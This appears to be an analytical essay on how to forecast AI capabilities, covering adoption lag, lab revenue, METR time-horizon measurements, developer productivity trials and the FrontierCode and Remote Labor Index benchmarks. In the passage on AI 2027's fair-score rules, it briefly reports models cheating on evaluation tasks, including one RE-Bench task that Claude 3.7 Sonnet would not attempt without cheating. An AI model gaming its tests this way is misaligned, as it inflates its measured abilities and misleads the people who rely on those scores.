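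Rules also affect how fast AI is adopted. Medical secretaries use AI at a rate of 16.8 percent, while a common method of predicting use from job tasks gives 61 percent. The St. Louis Fed column links such shortfalls to sensitive records, privacy rules and the consequences of errors. Byrnes's comparison also overlooks such rules, since even a highly skilled foreign surgeon can't start operating on arrival.

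Diffusion lag is real, and calling it "cope" is too strong. But these results don't refute Patel's main claim, which is about an AI that doesn't yet exist. Workers may need six months to learn to use AI because the AI can't learn their job in that time. An AI that learned on the job like a person would take on most of that effort, and differences between users would probably shrink.

This dispute also has a commercial version. OpenAI's *Ending the capability overhang* says the typical "power user" uses seven times as much of the models' reasoning as the typical user, and treats the difference as benefits that people are missing. The analyst Benedict Evans, whom Willison (2026) quotes, thinks talk of a "capability gap" may be a way to avoid admitting that the product doesn't yet suit most people.

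### Revenue

Patel also cites the AI labs' revenue as evidence. Knowledge workers earn tens of trillions of dollars a year, and he says the labs' revenue is four orders of magnitude short of what truly human-level models would earn. That was an exaggeration even in 2025, when OpenAI alone took in more than $20 billion, up from $2 billion in 2023, according to Inside Telecom's *OpenAI’s 2026 Goal Is More Practical AI Adoption*. Twenty trillion dollars of wages is a thousand times $20 billion, or three orders of magnitude more.

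The shortfall has since narrowed a great deal. Benjamin Todd (October 2026), in *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, puts the combined annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic at $100 billion by July 2026. Patel had expected the labs to earn hundreds of billions by 2030, and they may well get there sooner. If revenue reflects ability, as Patel argues, AI is quickly gaining the abilities it lacked. The growth also supports Alexander, who had suggested that what people will pay is the simplest measure of how much AI matters to them.

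Spending on AI can grow much faster than the work it buys. At one software company, the average programmer's monthly bill for Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, rose from $42 to $856 between July 2025 and April 2026, while the number of code changes each programmer submitted rose only about 1.7 times. Revenue is therefore a poor measure of AI's effects, though it is a good sign that companies want AI.

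### When a company orders its programmers to use AI

Those figures come from *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026), a detailed study of the company. In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer asked the engineers to use AI to double their output within a year, measured by the number of merged *pull requests*, which are code changes that a programmer submits for colleagues to check and accept. The researchers followed 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026.

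The company reached its target in the tenth month. Pull requests per active developer rose from 21.2 a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026, 2.09 times as many. Some of that rise might have happened anyway, so He and colleagues compared each developer before and after starting to use AI, and subtracted the change among developers whose AI use hadn't changed in the same month. Their main estimate is that AI use led to 1.46 times as many pull requests. Two stricter methods gave smaller effects that were not clearly different from zero, though these probably understate a gain that grows with use.

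Developers' output rose only about 12 percent when they started using AI, but it had nearly doubled by the ninth month. Longer hours explained at most a fifth of the increase. The researchers found little sign of cheating, since the typical pull request grew from 35 lines to 61. They can't say how much the extra code was worth.

The pressure then moved to code reviewers. The company's pull requests tripled while its pool of reviewers grew by half, so the load on each reviewer doubled. The share of changes that at least one human reviewed fell from 89 to 68 percent, and the share that an AI reviewed rose from 19 to 84 percent. The share that the company later had to undo stayed flat, which is somewhat reassuring, though this measure misses many kinds of defect.

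The doubling supports Narayanan and Kapoor on how people adopt tools, because this company was unusually keen and put no limit on its staff's AI use, yet still needed ten months and a lot of practice. It also supports Alexander on how long adoption takes, because ten months is much less than a decade, and the company got past its next bottleneck by handing much of the reviewing to AI too.

Another result fits Patel's view. Adopting AI raised output by 44 percent in code the company had started since 2022, but by 12 percent in older code, a gain that could have been chance. Old code tends to depend on unwritten knowledge, which an AI that can't learn on the job would lack. But the newer code also uses more modern technology, and the study can't separate the two explanations.

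### More code, but few more finished products

Demirer, Musolff and Yang (*Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, 2026) studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code. They matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active developer from the same week a year earlier. This avoids comparing AI users with people who might be using AI privately.

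AI tools that complete a line of code increased commits, or saved sets of changes, by 40 percent. The increase was 140 percent once developers added agents that work alongside them, and 180 percent with agents that work alone. The effect shrank at each step towards a finished product. With all three kinds of tool, developers produced 17.3 times as many lines of code and 2.5 times as many pull requests, worked on 1.5 times as many projects, and published 1.3 times as many releases, or versions ready for people to use.

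Demirer and colleagues explain this by human bottlenecks. They estimate an *elasticity of substitution* of 0.25 between what AI produces and the human effort that follows, where zero would mean that neither can replace the other at all. To see what that implies, suppose code (x) and human effort (h) both start at 1 and matter equally, which is an assumption made here for simplicity. Output is then

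q = (½x⁻³ + ½h⁻³)^(−1/3)

Doubling the code while human effort stays the same raises output by 21 percent. Seventeen times as much code raises it by 26 percent, and more code can't raise it further. Output could rise beyond that only if AI also took over some of the human effort, as it began to do with reviewing at the company He and colleagues studied.

This is the strongest evidence here for the normal-technology view, because writing software is what AI does best and programmers were among the first to adopt it. It is less decisive about the future, because the effects grew with each generation of tools and followed major model launches, which suggests that better models can shift the limit.

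Demirer and colleagues also checked whether people used the extra software. The number of new apps rose sharply in the Apple App Store and the Chrome Web Store, modestly on Google Play and very little on SourceForge, but total use of new apps in their first three months did not rise in any of the four. This favours neither side, because the data can't distinguish between poor apps, which would be a failure of capability, and good apps that take time to find an audience, which would be slow diffusion. The data also exclude software that companies write for their own use, where an employer's gains would mostly appear.

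### Alexander's three adopters

AI companies have adopted AI as eagerly as Alexander said they would. At the start of 2026 the median OpenAI researcher used coding agents only modestly, according to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026). By mid-August the median researcher used more than $600 worth of agent time a day at the prices customers pay, and the research organisation ran 3.1 eight-hour days of agent work for every day of human work. OpenAI's *How agents are transforming work* reports that the company's legal, finance and recruiting departments had made an agent their main AI tool by about April.

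These figures measure how long the agents ran, and are weak evidence of how much useful research they did. In over half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours, a human still had to step in at least once. The slow start also matters for AI 2027, since its calculation includes no time for researchers to change their habits. Either the agents weren't good enough until 2026 or researchers at the company that made them were slow to use them, and OpenAI's figures can't show which.

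The evidence on governments and militaries is much thinner. The Defense Department's contracts show only that it bought access to AI, which is the kind of evidence Narayanan and Kapoor warn about, and a survey of how often officials use AI doesn't distinguish drafting an email from setting policy. Alexander's best example of consequential use is the American tariffs of April 2025, whose odd formula resembled what four popular chatbots suggested when people asked them for a tariff policy. The government denied that AI had set the rates but wouldn't say who had calculated them.

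## Do test conditions understate or overstate what AI can do?

The same model can score higher or lower on a benchmark depending on how testers run it. Lifland and Jurkovic correct for errors in both directions, but their corrections for unrealistic tests are much larger than their allowance for stronger unreleased models. Narayanan and Kapoor think scores mostly overstate what AI can do, partly because turning a capable model into something useful takes work that the scores don't measure.

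### Prompts, tools and money

An AI agent is a model plus a *scaffold*, the software that gives the model tools and passes the results back to it. According to METR's time-horizon page, staff first try a new model on a small set of practice tasks, where they choose a scaffold and fix failures unrelated to ability, so that the test doesn't understate what the model can do. They then run the agent six times on each task in a larger set, which is kept separate because practising on it would overstate the model's ability.

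METR (2026) was able to compare two scaffolds when it moved its tests from Vivaria, which it had built itself, to Inspect, an open-source system from the UK AI Security Institute. On the same tasks, GPT-4o's time horizon was 9.2 minutes under Vivaria and 6.0 under Inspect. OpenAI's o3 fell from 94 minutes to 78, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 rose from 122 to 164. If horizons double every 4.5 months, as Lifland and Jurkovic assumed, the GPT-4o difference equals nearly three months of AI progress and the o3 difference about one. On the enlarged set of tasks the differences almost vanished, with o3 at 116 minutes under one system and 119 under the other. So the choice between two competent general-purpose scaffolds matters little, but the comparison doesn't cover a careless set-up or one built for a particular job.

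Testers also spend far less on models than on people. Lifland and Jurkovic estimated from METR's data that, on the median HCAST task, running the AI cost about a thirtieth as much as paying the human. Spending as much on the AI as on the human might raise scores only a little. Lifland guessed that an agent with a 40 percent success rate at human cost and speed would reach 45 to 50 percent if given ten times as long.

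Measured horizons can still badly understate what agents can do when given an exact specification. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, points to agents that wrote a web browser or a C compiler, or moved a huge game to a new platform. These jobs would take a person weeks or months, and the agents' results were imperfect but better than their measured horizons had suggested. Cotra, who works at METR, thought agents already had a horizon of more than 100 hours on work this well specified, while the longest horizon METR had measured was about 12 hours.

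### Models that outsiders can't test

METR's published time horizons are for public models, but AI companies have newer models they haven't released. Lifland and Jurkovic's trend lines come from public models, so they predict when the public first sees a superhuman coder, which is later than when the company has one. To correct for this, Lifland and Jurkovic subtract 1.2 months from their forecast, with an 80 percent range from about a week to six months.

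If the horizon doubles every 4.5 months, a lead of 1.2 months makes the internal model's horizon about 20 percent longer than the public one's, and a lead of six months makes it two and a half times as long. The evidence for either lead is thin. Lifland and Jurkovic mention a rumour that OpenAI released GPT-4 seven months after the main stage of its training ended, and an announcement indicating a gap of one month for xAI's Grok 3.

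A company can't be behind its own releases, so this error always understates what the company has, and outsiders have little chance of finding out by how much. For its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR had unusually close access to the company and could freely publish its main conclusions about risk. But Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to remove "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers".

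### Keeping the best attempt

With *Best-of-K*, testers run a model K times on a task and keep the best result. If one attempt has a 20 percent chance of success, ten independent attempts have an 89 percent chance of producing at least one success:

1 − 0.8¹⁰ = 0.89

Making ten attempts helps only if someone can tell which one worked. An employer who picks one at random still has a 20 percent chance of choosing one that worked.

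On RE-Bench, an automatic scorer will score work in progress at any time. At the rates observed, an agent would check its score between 200 and 300 times in eight hours, and a human expert would check 27 times. Lifland and Jurkovic also fitted their curve to past scores from models that were allowed 16 hours on each problem, while the human experts had eight.

Whether automatic scoring overstates an AI's ability depends on the job. An engineer speeding up a program can time it as often as she likes, so an agent that tries 200 versions is using a method that would also work on the job. But someone choosing next year's research direction gets no score for months. FutureSearch's forecasters put the feedback-loop gap at 18 months, but they expected that by the time agents could handle month-long projects in very large codebases, they would rely on the scorer no more than humans do. Naam (2026)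 is less hopeful, arguing in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that automatic scoring has led forecasters to expect far longer horizons than OpenAI and Google see in their own work.

### AI 2027's rules for a fair score

Lifland and Jurkovic took their rules for a fair RE-Bench score from a survey in which forecasters predicted AI progress in 2025. Testers may use any tools, scaffolds or other techniques while the model runs, on two conditions.

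One condition for a fair comparison is that the AI has no systematic unfair advantage over the people it competes with. For example, it can't use the internet if they couldn't, or have many answers marked when they had only one. Counting the best of several attempts (best-of-K) is acceptable on RE-Bench because the human experts could check their scores too, but it would be cheating on a bar exam.

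The other condition is *human cost parity*. The computing power that the AI uses on a task can't cost more than paying a person to do the task equally well. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an expert charges $100 an hour and needs eight hours. The limit is then $800, and an agent whose attempts cost $40 each gets 20 of them. If each attempt has a 2 percent chance of reaching some high score, 20 attempts reach it about a third of the time. If computing prices then fall tenfold, the same $800 buys 200 attempts, which reach it 98 percent of the time even though the model hasn't improved.

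This isn't a flaw for AI 2027's purposes, because a superhuman coder has to be cheap as well as capable. But it means falling prices can bring an AI to saturation, the RE-Bench score from which AI 2027 starts counting its gaps, before the AI gets any better at judging its own work.

The rules also cover tests made up of separate questions, of which an AI may solve only some. Testers rank the questions by what a person would charge to solve them and add up the prices of the cheapest ones, counting as many as the AI solved. For each question the AI failed, they add the highest price in that group. For example, if people would charge $10, $20, $50 and $100 for four questions and the AI solves two, its spending limit is $10 plus $20, plus another $20 for each of the two it failed, or $70 in total. The aim is to hold people and AI to the same fixed budget per question.

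Lifland and Jurkovic dropped two RE-Bench problems that even these rules couldn't make fair. One depends on luck, so a model is almost certain to pass it with enough attempts. METR hadn't found a prompt that got Claude 3.7 Sonnet to try the other without cheating.

Models can cheat on the other tasks too. METR checks its time-horizon runs for cheating using language models, keyword searches and manual checks, and several people review each suspicious run before deciding whether to change its score. Any cheating they miss makes the model look more capable than it is.

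### The people on the other side of the comparison

A time horizon also depends on the people who did the tasks first. METR hires professionals with about five years of relevant experience on average, and generally gives them the same instructions and tools as the AI. According to a review on the blog emptysqua.re, METR paid them extra for speed or success in the original tests. The professionals failed if they gave up, submitted a wrong answer or ran out of time after eight hours. The AI models had no time limit and a generous allowance of text, so they could fail only by submitting wrong answers.

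The people whose working times set the length of each task are new to the project, which is one reason Lifland raised the time horizon he required. If a newcomer takes four hours to do a job that the regular engineer does in one, an AI that completes it gets credit for a four-hour task.

Lifland and Jurkovic's two methods measure an AI's time horizon by how long tasks take different groups of people. In the gap method, the AI has already matched the best experts on RE-Bench, so its horizon is measured by how long tasks take top experts. The method that extends METR's trend uses the time METR's contractors take. An eight-hour horizon is therefore harder to reach in the gap method, and Lifland and Jurkovic added a note in December 2025 apologising for the confusion.

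METR's calculation makes AI look worse by leaving out failed human attempts. It sets each task's length to the geometric mean of the successful times. Suppose one engineer finishes in two hours, another in four, and a third gives up after eight. METR would record the task as 2.8 hours long. If the third engineer would have needed 16 hours, the true average is about five hours, and METR gives an AI that solves the task too little credit. ErnestScribbler (2026) redid the analysis in the LessWrong post *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* and found that accounting for failed attempts raises AI horizons by 28 to 47 percent.

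The reanalysis also tested what would happen if all of METR's human times were wrong in the same direction, by about as much as one tester typically differs from another. Horizons would move by a factor of 2.3 either way, which is 1.2 doublings, or between five and six months of progress at Lifland's rate. The doubling time changed by less than 10 percent in every version, so a forecast that relies on the trend is safer than a claim that a model has a five-hour horizon. However, ErnestScribbler couldn't rule out that METR gave its harder tasks to stronger people, which would make those tasks look shorter than they are and affect the trend.

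If one doubling takes 4.5 months, several of these errors can be converted into months of AI progress. The conversions are a reader's calculations, except for the internal lead figure and Jurkovic's estimate of 4 to 8 months for keeping the best attempt.

| Test condition | Effect on the AI's score | Months of AI progress |
|---|---|---|
| Which of METR's two scaffolds it uses | Either way | Up to 3 |
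| Better models exist inside the company | Understates | 1.2 (0.25 to 6) |
| METR drops failed human attempts | Understates | 1.6 to 2.5 |
| Testers keep the best attempt on RE-Bench | Overstates, if the job has no scorer | 4 to 8 |
| Human testers are new to the code | Overstates | 10 to 19 |

The last row converts the 5-to-18-fold difference that Kwa and colleagues found between contractors and regular maintainers. This penalty should shrink on longer projects, but even half of it would be the largest error in the table.

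### Getting a good performance as product work

Most elicitation belongs to the second of Narayanan and Kapoor's four stages, building products. METR needs at least one or two weeks to evaluate a model, with specialist staff and a set of tasks that computers can score. A hospital has no such specialists or tasks. Before its staff can tune a prompt or choose a tool, they have to decide what a good answer looks like, and someone has to read the answers.

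OpenAI has started to send its own staff to do this work. Narayanan and Kapoor describe how the company's "Forward Deployed Engineers" work with the tractor maker John Deere, and directly with farmers, on personalised advice about pesticides. They also consider GPT-5, with its automatic choice of model, a product success. They see both as signs that AI developers are reluctantly accepting that they must build products and help customers adopt them.

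On this reading, a score that experts worked hard to get shows what a product could do once built, but overstates what customers can do with the model today. Spending more per task or using a better scaffold raises the score without getting the product to customers sooner.

The argument is weaker for AI companies, whose staff are probably better than anyone else at getting results from their own models. METR's scaffold comparison also supports this, since two general-purpose systems did about equally well on coding tasks without much customization. This helps the case for AI 2027, whose scenario depends on coding inside an AI company, but it doesn't show how long it takes to build a reliable assistant for farmers.

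### Time horizons at the end of 2026

In January 2026, METR replaced its original task suite with Time Horizon 1.1. It added 73 tasks and removed 15, which brought the total from 170 to 228, and revised another 53. Most of the revised or removed tasks had confusing instructions or faulty scoring, or were easy to cheat on. The number of tasks that take a person eight hours or more rose from 14 to 31, but METR had timed people on only 5 of the 31 and estimated the times for the rest.

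When METR changed its tasks, the horizon's doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131, because the new suite lowered the estimates for two versions of GPT-4 by 35 and 57 percent and raised GPT-5's by 55 percent. METR thinks the new tasks probably have a slightly different spread of difficulty. AI Futures' *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) lists the faster trend, along with strong results from new models, among its reasons for shortening its own estimate of the doubling time. So part of that revision came from the change in tasks rather than from faster progress. AI Futures admits the trend has flaws but still calls it "the best individual piece of evidence" for forecasting when AI will automate coding.

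By February the new suite was almost too easy. Claude Opus 4.6 had a 50% horizon of about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours, according to Cotra. The ends of that range are 3.6 doublings apart, or about 16 months of progress at Lifland's rate. The range is so wide because finding the point where a model fails half the time requires many tasks that it fails. The suite had 19 software tasks longer than eight hours, and Opus 4.6 solved 14 of them at least once. In May METR added Claude Mythos Preview, along with METR's warning about measurements above 16 hours.

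Nguyen and Fithian found that the time a task takes humans is an uneven measure of its difficulty for AI, and that difficulty rises most slowly between 2 and 30 minutes. A small improvement could therefore carry a model through that whole range. AI passed through it in about 2024, the year whose rapid growth Lifland cited as a sign of acceleration. But the time horizon then grew from one hour for Claude 3.7 Sonnet in early 2025 to 12 hours for Opus 4.6 a year later, doubling roughly every three and a half months, and all of that growth was above 30 minutes.

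METR published its next round on 20 November 2026 in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty, Jurkovic and colleagues, 2026), whose full title adds that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) relays a report by The Information that recent models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, or roughly 40 hours. The horizon is still doubling about every 3.6 months. In January Cotra forecast a horizon of 24 hours for the end of 2026, with a one-in-five chance of more than 40, then raised the forecast to over 100 hours after seeing Opus 4.6. The January forecast was too low, and the later one looks too high unless the horizon jumps in the last weeks of the year.

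The November update also has much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. In one, models had to design new tests of AI, and METR's staff found none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Kapoor welcomed the change in tasks and said he wasn't surprised that models fall short on this kind of work.

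Harder tasks may not keep the measure useful for long. Cotra doubts that "time horizon" means much once tasks take several weeks, because people can split long projects up. Five engineers can't usefully share an hour's debugging, but a month's work on an online shop splits easily into parts such as a checkout page and a stock list. A year-long software project may be a bundle of tasks that each take a few weeks. In the extreme case, agents that reliably complete 80-hour tasks could keep a project of any size moving, with some of them managing the rest.

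Cotra expects this to work only in part, since dividing a six-month project cleanly among workers who never see the whole might itself take two months. A METR colleague suggested measuring tasks by the calendar time a large team would need instead of one person's hours. The two measures have been nearly equal on METR's tasks so far, but should diverge as tasks get longer. If team time tracks difficulty better, time horizons measured in one person's hours will start to grow faster than exponentially even while the difficulty of the tasks AI can do rises at a steady pace. That would produce Lifland's accelerating curve, at about the task lengths where METR's measurements are least reliable.

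## How well do test scores predict results on real work?

AI does worse than its benchmark scores suggest when researchers judge its work by the standards of the people who would use it, but the shortfall has shrunk as models have improved. METR has timed programmers with and without AI, and has asked the people who run software projects whether they would accept AI's code. Other groups have since built benchmarks that test whether AI's code would be accepted, and benchmarks made from paid freelance jobs. Lifland and Jurkovic had none of these results in April 2025, when they estimated that getting from a good RE-Bench score to a superhuman coder would take around three years of progress.

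### A trial in which AI slowed programmers down

Between February and June 2025, METR ran a randomised trial with 16 experienced open-source developers. The developers listed jobs they planned to do on their own projects, and METR randomly decided for each one whether they could use AI. Each developer did some jobs with AI and some without, so a fast developer couldn't skew the comparison.

In a later update, METR (2026) restates its finding that tasks took the developers 19 percent longer when they could use AI, with a confidence interval from 2 to 39 percent. This equals a coding uplift of 0.84 (1 divided by 1.19). On average, the developers overestimated AI's effect by about 40 percentage points, so they believed it had made them roughly 20 percent faster.

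The slowdown surprised METR, partly because the best models of the time could fix 40 to 52 percent of the problems in *SWE-bench Verified* on their own. That benchmark has 500 real problem reports from open-source projects and uses automatic tests to check each fix. One would expect a model that can do about half of such work alone to save a programmer some time.

The trial was small, and its participants were probably among the people AI could help least, because they already knew their code well and worked fast without it. Coding agents also became widespread only later in 2025, so the 19 percent figure is now out of date. But the error in the developers' own estimates still matters, because many current claims about how much AI speeds up coding rely on programmers' own estimates.

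### The developers who wouldn't work without AI

METR began a second trial in August 2025 with newer tools. The 57 developers, 10 of them from the first trial, did more than 800 tasks across 143 projects. Returning developers took 18 percent less time with AI (with an interval from 38 percent less to 9 percent more), and new developers took 4 percent less (15 percent less to 9 percent more). These are speedups of about 1.2 and 1.04 times, and both intervals include no effect.

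METR thinks the true speed-up was probably higher, because the trial lost the developers and tasks that AI helped most. Some developers refused to take part because they would have had to do half their work without AI. Between 30 and 50 percent of participants said they had held back some tasks because they didn't want to risk doing them without AI. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which made it easier to refuse.

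Leaving out even a few jobs can hide most of AI's benefit. As an invented example, suppose a developer has nine jobs that each take 10 hours by hand and 9.6 with AI, and a tenth that takes 20 hours by hand and 2 with AI. AI cuts the total from 110 hours to 88.4, a 1.24x speedup. If the developer withholds the tenth job, METR measures a drop from 90 hours to 86.4, a 1.04x speedup. One participant described avoiding this kind of job, where AI needed 2 hours and a person needed 20.

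Timing jobs had also become harder, because developers who ran several agents at once, or did something else while an agent worked, couldn't say how long a job had taken. One developer finished none of the jobs that METR had assigned to be done without AI. METR calls the data "only very weak evidence" for how much the speed-up has grown, and is redesigning the study.

In the meantime METR has gone back to surveys, and between February and April 2026 it asked 349 technical workers, including software engineers, researchers and founders, how much AI sped up their tasks. The median answer was 3 times (METR, 2026). When asked how much more valuable AI made their work, they gave lower answers, with medians from 1.4 to 2 times. Someone who uses AI to build a dashboard in an hour has saved many hours of typing, but the dashboard may hardly matter to the project.

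These answers are probably too high. Only about 2 percent of the people METR emailed cold replied. METR looked closely at seven people who claimed gains of tenfold or more. It could see the finished work of two of them and was confident that both had overstated the gain. METR's own staff, who know the 2025 result best, reported the smallest gains of any group.

The survey also asked people to recall their uplift in March 2025, when the first trial was running. They remembered an uplift of 1.3, while the trial measured 0.84 for its developers at about that time. If people in 2026 overstated by the same proportion, their present estimate of 2 would shrink to about 1.3. This correction is crude, since the two groups did different work and one figure measures value while the other measures speed, but the result is close to the top figure from the second trial. The AI 2027 authors now use estimates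 of coding uplift in their forecasts, so the difference between 1.3 and 2 matters to those forecasts.

### Would the maintainers accept the code?

A benchmark can also overstate AI's ability if its automatic tests accept work that a person would send back. To measure this, METR asked four maintainers from three of the projects in SWE-bench Verified to review 296 AI-written changes. Five models wrote the changes, from an early Claude 3.5 Sonnet in mid-2024 to Claude Sonnet 4.5 in late 2025. The maintainers didn't know whether a person or an AI had written each change.

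Reviewers disagree with one another, so METR also gave the maintainers 47 human-written changes that the projects had already accepted. The maintainers approved 68 percent of these. METR counts that rate as a score of 100 percent, so a model scores 50 percent if the maintainers approve 34 percent of its changes.

According to METR (2026), maintainers would still have rejected about half of the AI changes that passed the tests, even after this adjustment. On average, the maintainers' scores were about 24 percentage points below the automatic ones. Some of the rejected changes had poor style or ignored the project's conventions, while others broke code elsewhere or didn't fix the problem. When the maintainers looked at failed changes for 27 problems, they found only one where the tests had rejected a good fix. However, OpenAI warns that tests written to check one particular solution can be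 too strict.

METR doesn't conclude that the models were incapable of acceptable work. Each had one attempt with no feedback, while a human contributor would usually revise after a review, and METR thinks better prompting could solve many of the problems. The maintainers couldn't run the usual automatic checks and might have recognised an old human fix. METR also told them to ignore missing tests, which favoured the AI. The changes were small, with the human versions averaging about 17 lines.

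The five models passed the tests on 265 of 475 attempts, or 56 percent, and their pass rate rose by about 28 points a year. At that pace, the 24-point shortfall is about ten months of progress. That is longer than the median delays of 6 and 3 months that Lifland and Jurkovic, respectively, allow for working without good feedback, but well inside both of their ranges. The shortfall only loosely matches their category, because the maintainers often objected to style, and a model can learn a project's style more easily than it can learn to cope with a vague goal.

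METR also found that the maintainers' scores rose 9.6 points a year more slowly than the test scores. It treats this as weak evidence, since the difference shrinks to 4.1 points, with a standard error of 12.1, when only models that were the best at their release are counted. The pattern was reversed in the scikit-learn project, which supplied two of the four maintainers.

### A benchmark that maintainers wrote

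Cognition, which makes the coding agent Devin, built a benchmark around METR's question. *Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) describes how maintainers of 36 open-source projects wrote 150 tasks and listed their requirements for accepting a solution. Each task took more than 40 hours to prepare. A solution scores zero if it fails any requirement marked as a *blocker*. The other requirements, such as readability, affect the scores of solutions that meet all the blockers.

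One task shows a flaw that ordinary tests miss. A maintainer wanted a single function to print every warning in a program. Claude Opus 4.8 wrote the function but used it only for the first line of long warnings and printed the other lines directly. The output on screen looks identical, but if someone later changes the function to send warnings to a file, only the first line of each long warning will reach the file. The maintainer had made this grounds for rejection, so the solution failed.

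SWE-bench Pro, a harder successor to SWE-bench Verified, relies on automatic tests. Published scores on both SWE-bench Pro and FrontierCode's 50 hardest tasks exist for four models, and The Decoder reports both scores for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.

| Model | SWE-bench Pro | FrontierCode, 50 hardest tasks | FrontierCode as a share of SWE-bench Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 54.2% | 4.7% | 9% |
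| GPT-5.5 | 58.6% | 6.3% | 11% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 69.2% | 13.4% | 19% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 80.3% | 29.3% | 36% |

The difference between any one model's two scores means little, because the tasks differ in difficulty as well as in how strictly they are marked. Opus 4.8 scored 51.8 percent across all 150 FrontierCode tasks. The last column is more informative, as it shows that better models lose a smaller share of their score when the marking gets stricter and the tasks get harder.

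In October 2026 Cognition replaced these tasks with a harder set. Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026) says that its solutions change 89 percent more lines of code and 67 percent more files than those of version 1.1, the previous release, in codebases a quarter larger. The new criteria also check *thoroughness*, for example whether an AI that fixes a bug in one place notices the same bug in a similar place nearby. The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, fell from 54.6 percent on version 1.1 to 45.5. Kimi K3, which had been about ten points behind, fell from 44.2 to 17.7.

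By November the best score was 49.1 percent, which Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) reports for Claude Fable 5.2. The score is an average in which a solution gets zero if it misses a blocker and at most 100 if it meets them all, so at least 49.1 percent of the solutions met every blocker. The score doesn't mean that maintainers would accept 49.1 percent of the model's changes.

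That is a big improvement on the models of 2025, but there are reasons for caution. Cognition competes with some of the companies whose models it ranks. It keeps the tasks private so that models can't train on them, which also stops outsiders from checking them. A language model does some of the marking, including for code quality. Cognition says its marking makes 81 percent fewer errors than that of other leading benchmarks, but it made that comparison itself.

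### Whole freelance projects

The *Remote Labor Index* tests AI on work other than coding. The Center for AI Safety and Scale AI built it from 240 finished freelance jobs in 23 fields, such as architecture, animation, music and data analysis. According to Epoch AI's *Remote Labor Index*, the jobs took professionals more than 6,000 hours in total and were worth over $140,000, or about 25 hours and $600 per job. An AI gets the client's instructions and files, and human judges compare its work with what the professional delivered. The *automation rate* is the share of jobs where the AI's work is at least as good.

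In the first results from *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika et al., 2025), the best agent had an automation rate of 2.5 percent, or 6 of 240 jobs. Less than eight months later, the rate was 15.8 percent, or about 38 jobs, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*. The Decoder gives the same result as 16.1 percent.

| Model | Automation rate |
|---|---|
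| Best agent at launch, October 2025 | 2.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 4.2% |
| GPT-5.5 | 6.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8.3% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 15.8% |

Some of the rise comes from better elicitation. For the last three models, the Center for AI Safety used stronger scaffolds, gave each project up to 24 hours and added a second agent that criticised the work until it accepted the work or the budget ran out. The budget was $50 a project, or $150 for Fable 5. Even $150 is a quarter of what the average freelancer earned per project, so the testers could have spent much more under AI 2027's rule of human cost parity.

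Most of the work was still not good enough. Fable 5 redesigned a client's engagement ring much better than earlier models had, but a careless setting for the stone made the ring look unprofessional. GPT-5.5 submitted an attractive picture of a bathroom made with an image generator, but the 3D model it was meant to show was crude and had no textures.

This also explains why an AI judge was a poor substitute for a human one. The Center for AI Safety built an automatic judge and adjusted it until it agreed with people about older models. The judge then gave GPT-5.5 a score of 17.9 percent and Opus 4.8 a score of 18.8 percent, while people had given them 6.3 and 8.3 percent. It ranked the models in nearly the right order, but anyone relying on its scores would have thought the gap was closing two or three times as fast as it was. Catching the fake bathroom required opening the project in 3D software,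 which AI judges do badly for the same reasons that AI workers do. FrontierCode's AI marking is narrower and Cognition has checked it more closely, but it could have the same weakness.

One assumption behind AI 2027 is that tasks that take people longer are harder for AI. METR's time horizon depends on this, but on the Remote Labor Index, AI did no worse on longer jobs. Models finished some digital art in minutes that would take a person hours, but failed at quick tasks such as transcribing music or trying out a real-time game. The Center for AI Safety says the assumption does hold in coding, which is what matters for AI 2027's superhuman coder. But a longer time horizon in coding is little help in predicting when AI will be able to do an architect's job.

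Even a perfect score on the index would not show that AI could do a freelancer's whole job, because the projects are largely self-contained and come with the instructions already written and the files gathered. A working architect also has to find out what the client wants and deal with the builder when something doesn't fit. Brand and Burnham (2026), in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, reviewed the index and two similar benchmarks and concluded that progress on them should still go along with real usefulness.

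### How much work fits into an engineer's day?

All of these tests use tasks that somebody chose. Another approach is to look at what engineers with the best tools actually produce. Epoch AI studied 41 core contributors to Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, whose code is public. Three language models estimated how many hours an experienced engineer without AI would have needed for each accepted change, and Epoch added up those hours for each contributor's working day.

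| Quarter | Working days studied | Days with 12 or more hours of unassisted work | Days with 24 or more hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| April to June 2025 | 101 | 14.9% | 2.0% |
| July to September 2025 | 422 | 7.1% | 0.7% |
| October to December 2025 | 578 | 7.3% | 1.0% |
| January to March 2026 | 913 | 18.0% | 5.1% |
| April to June 2026 | 844 | 25.1% | 8.2% |

On 8.2 percent of days in the latest quarter, the work done would have taken a person more than 24 hours without AI. The first quarter's figure of 2 percent represents only two days, so the growth began in 2026. Even in the latest quarter, the output on three-quarters of days was worth less than 12 hours of unassisted work.

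Epoch says to read these figures only as an upper bound on the time that AI saved. They reflect how long it would take to write the same code by hand, but without AI the engineers would have built less or found a simpler design. For example, an engineer might spend one hour with an agent on a tool that would have taken 20 hours by hand and that nobody would otherwise have built. The engineer gets credit for 20 hours, even though the tool may be worth only two hours of work.

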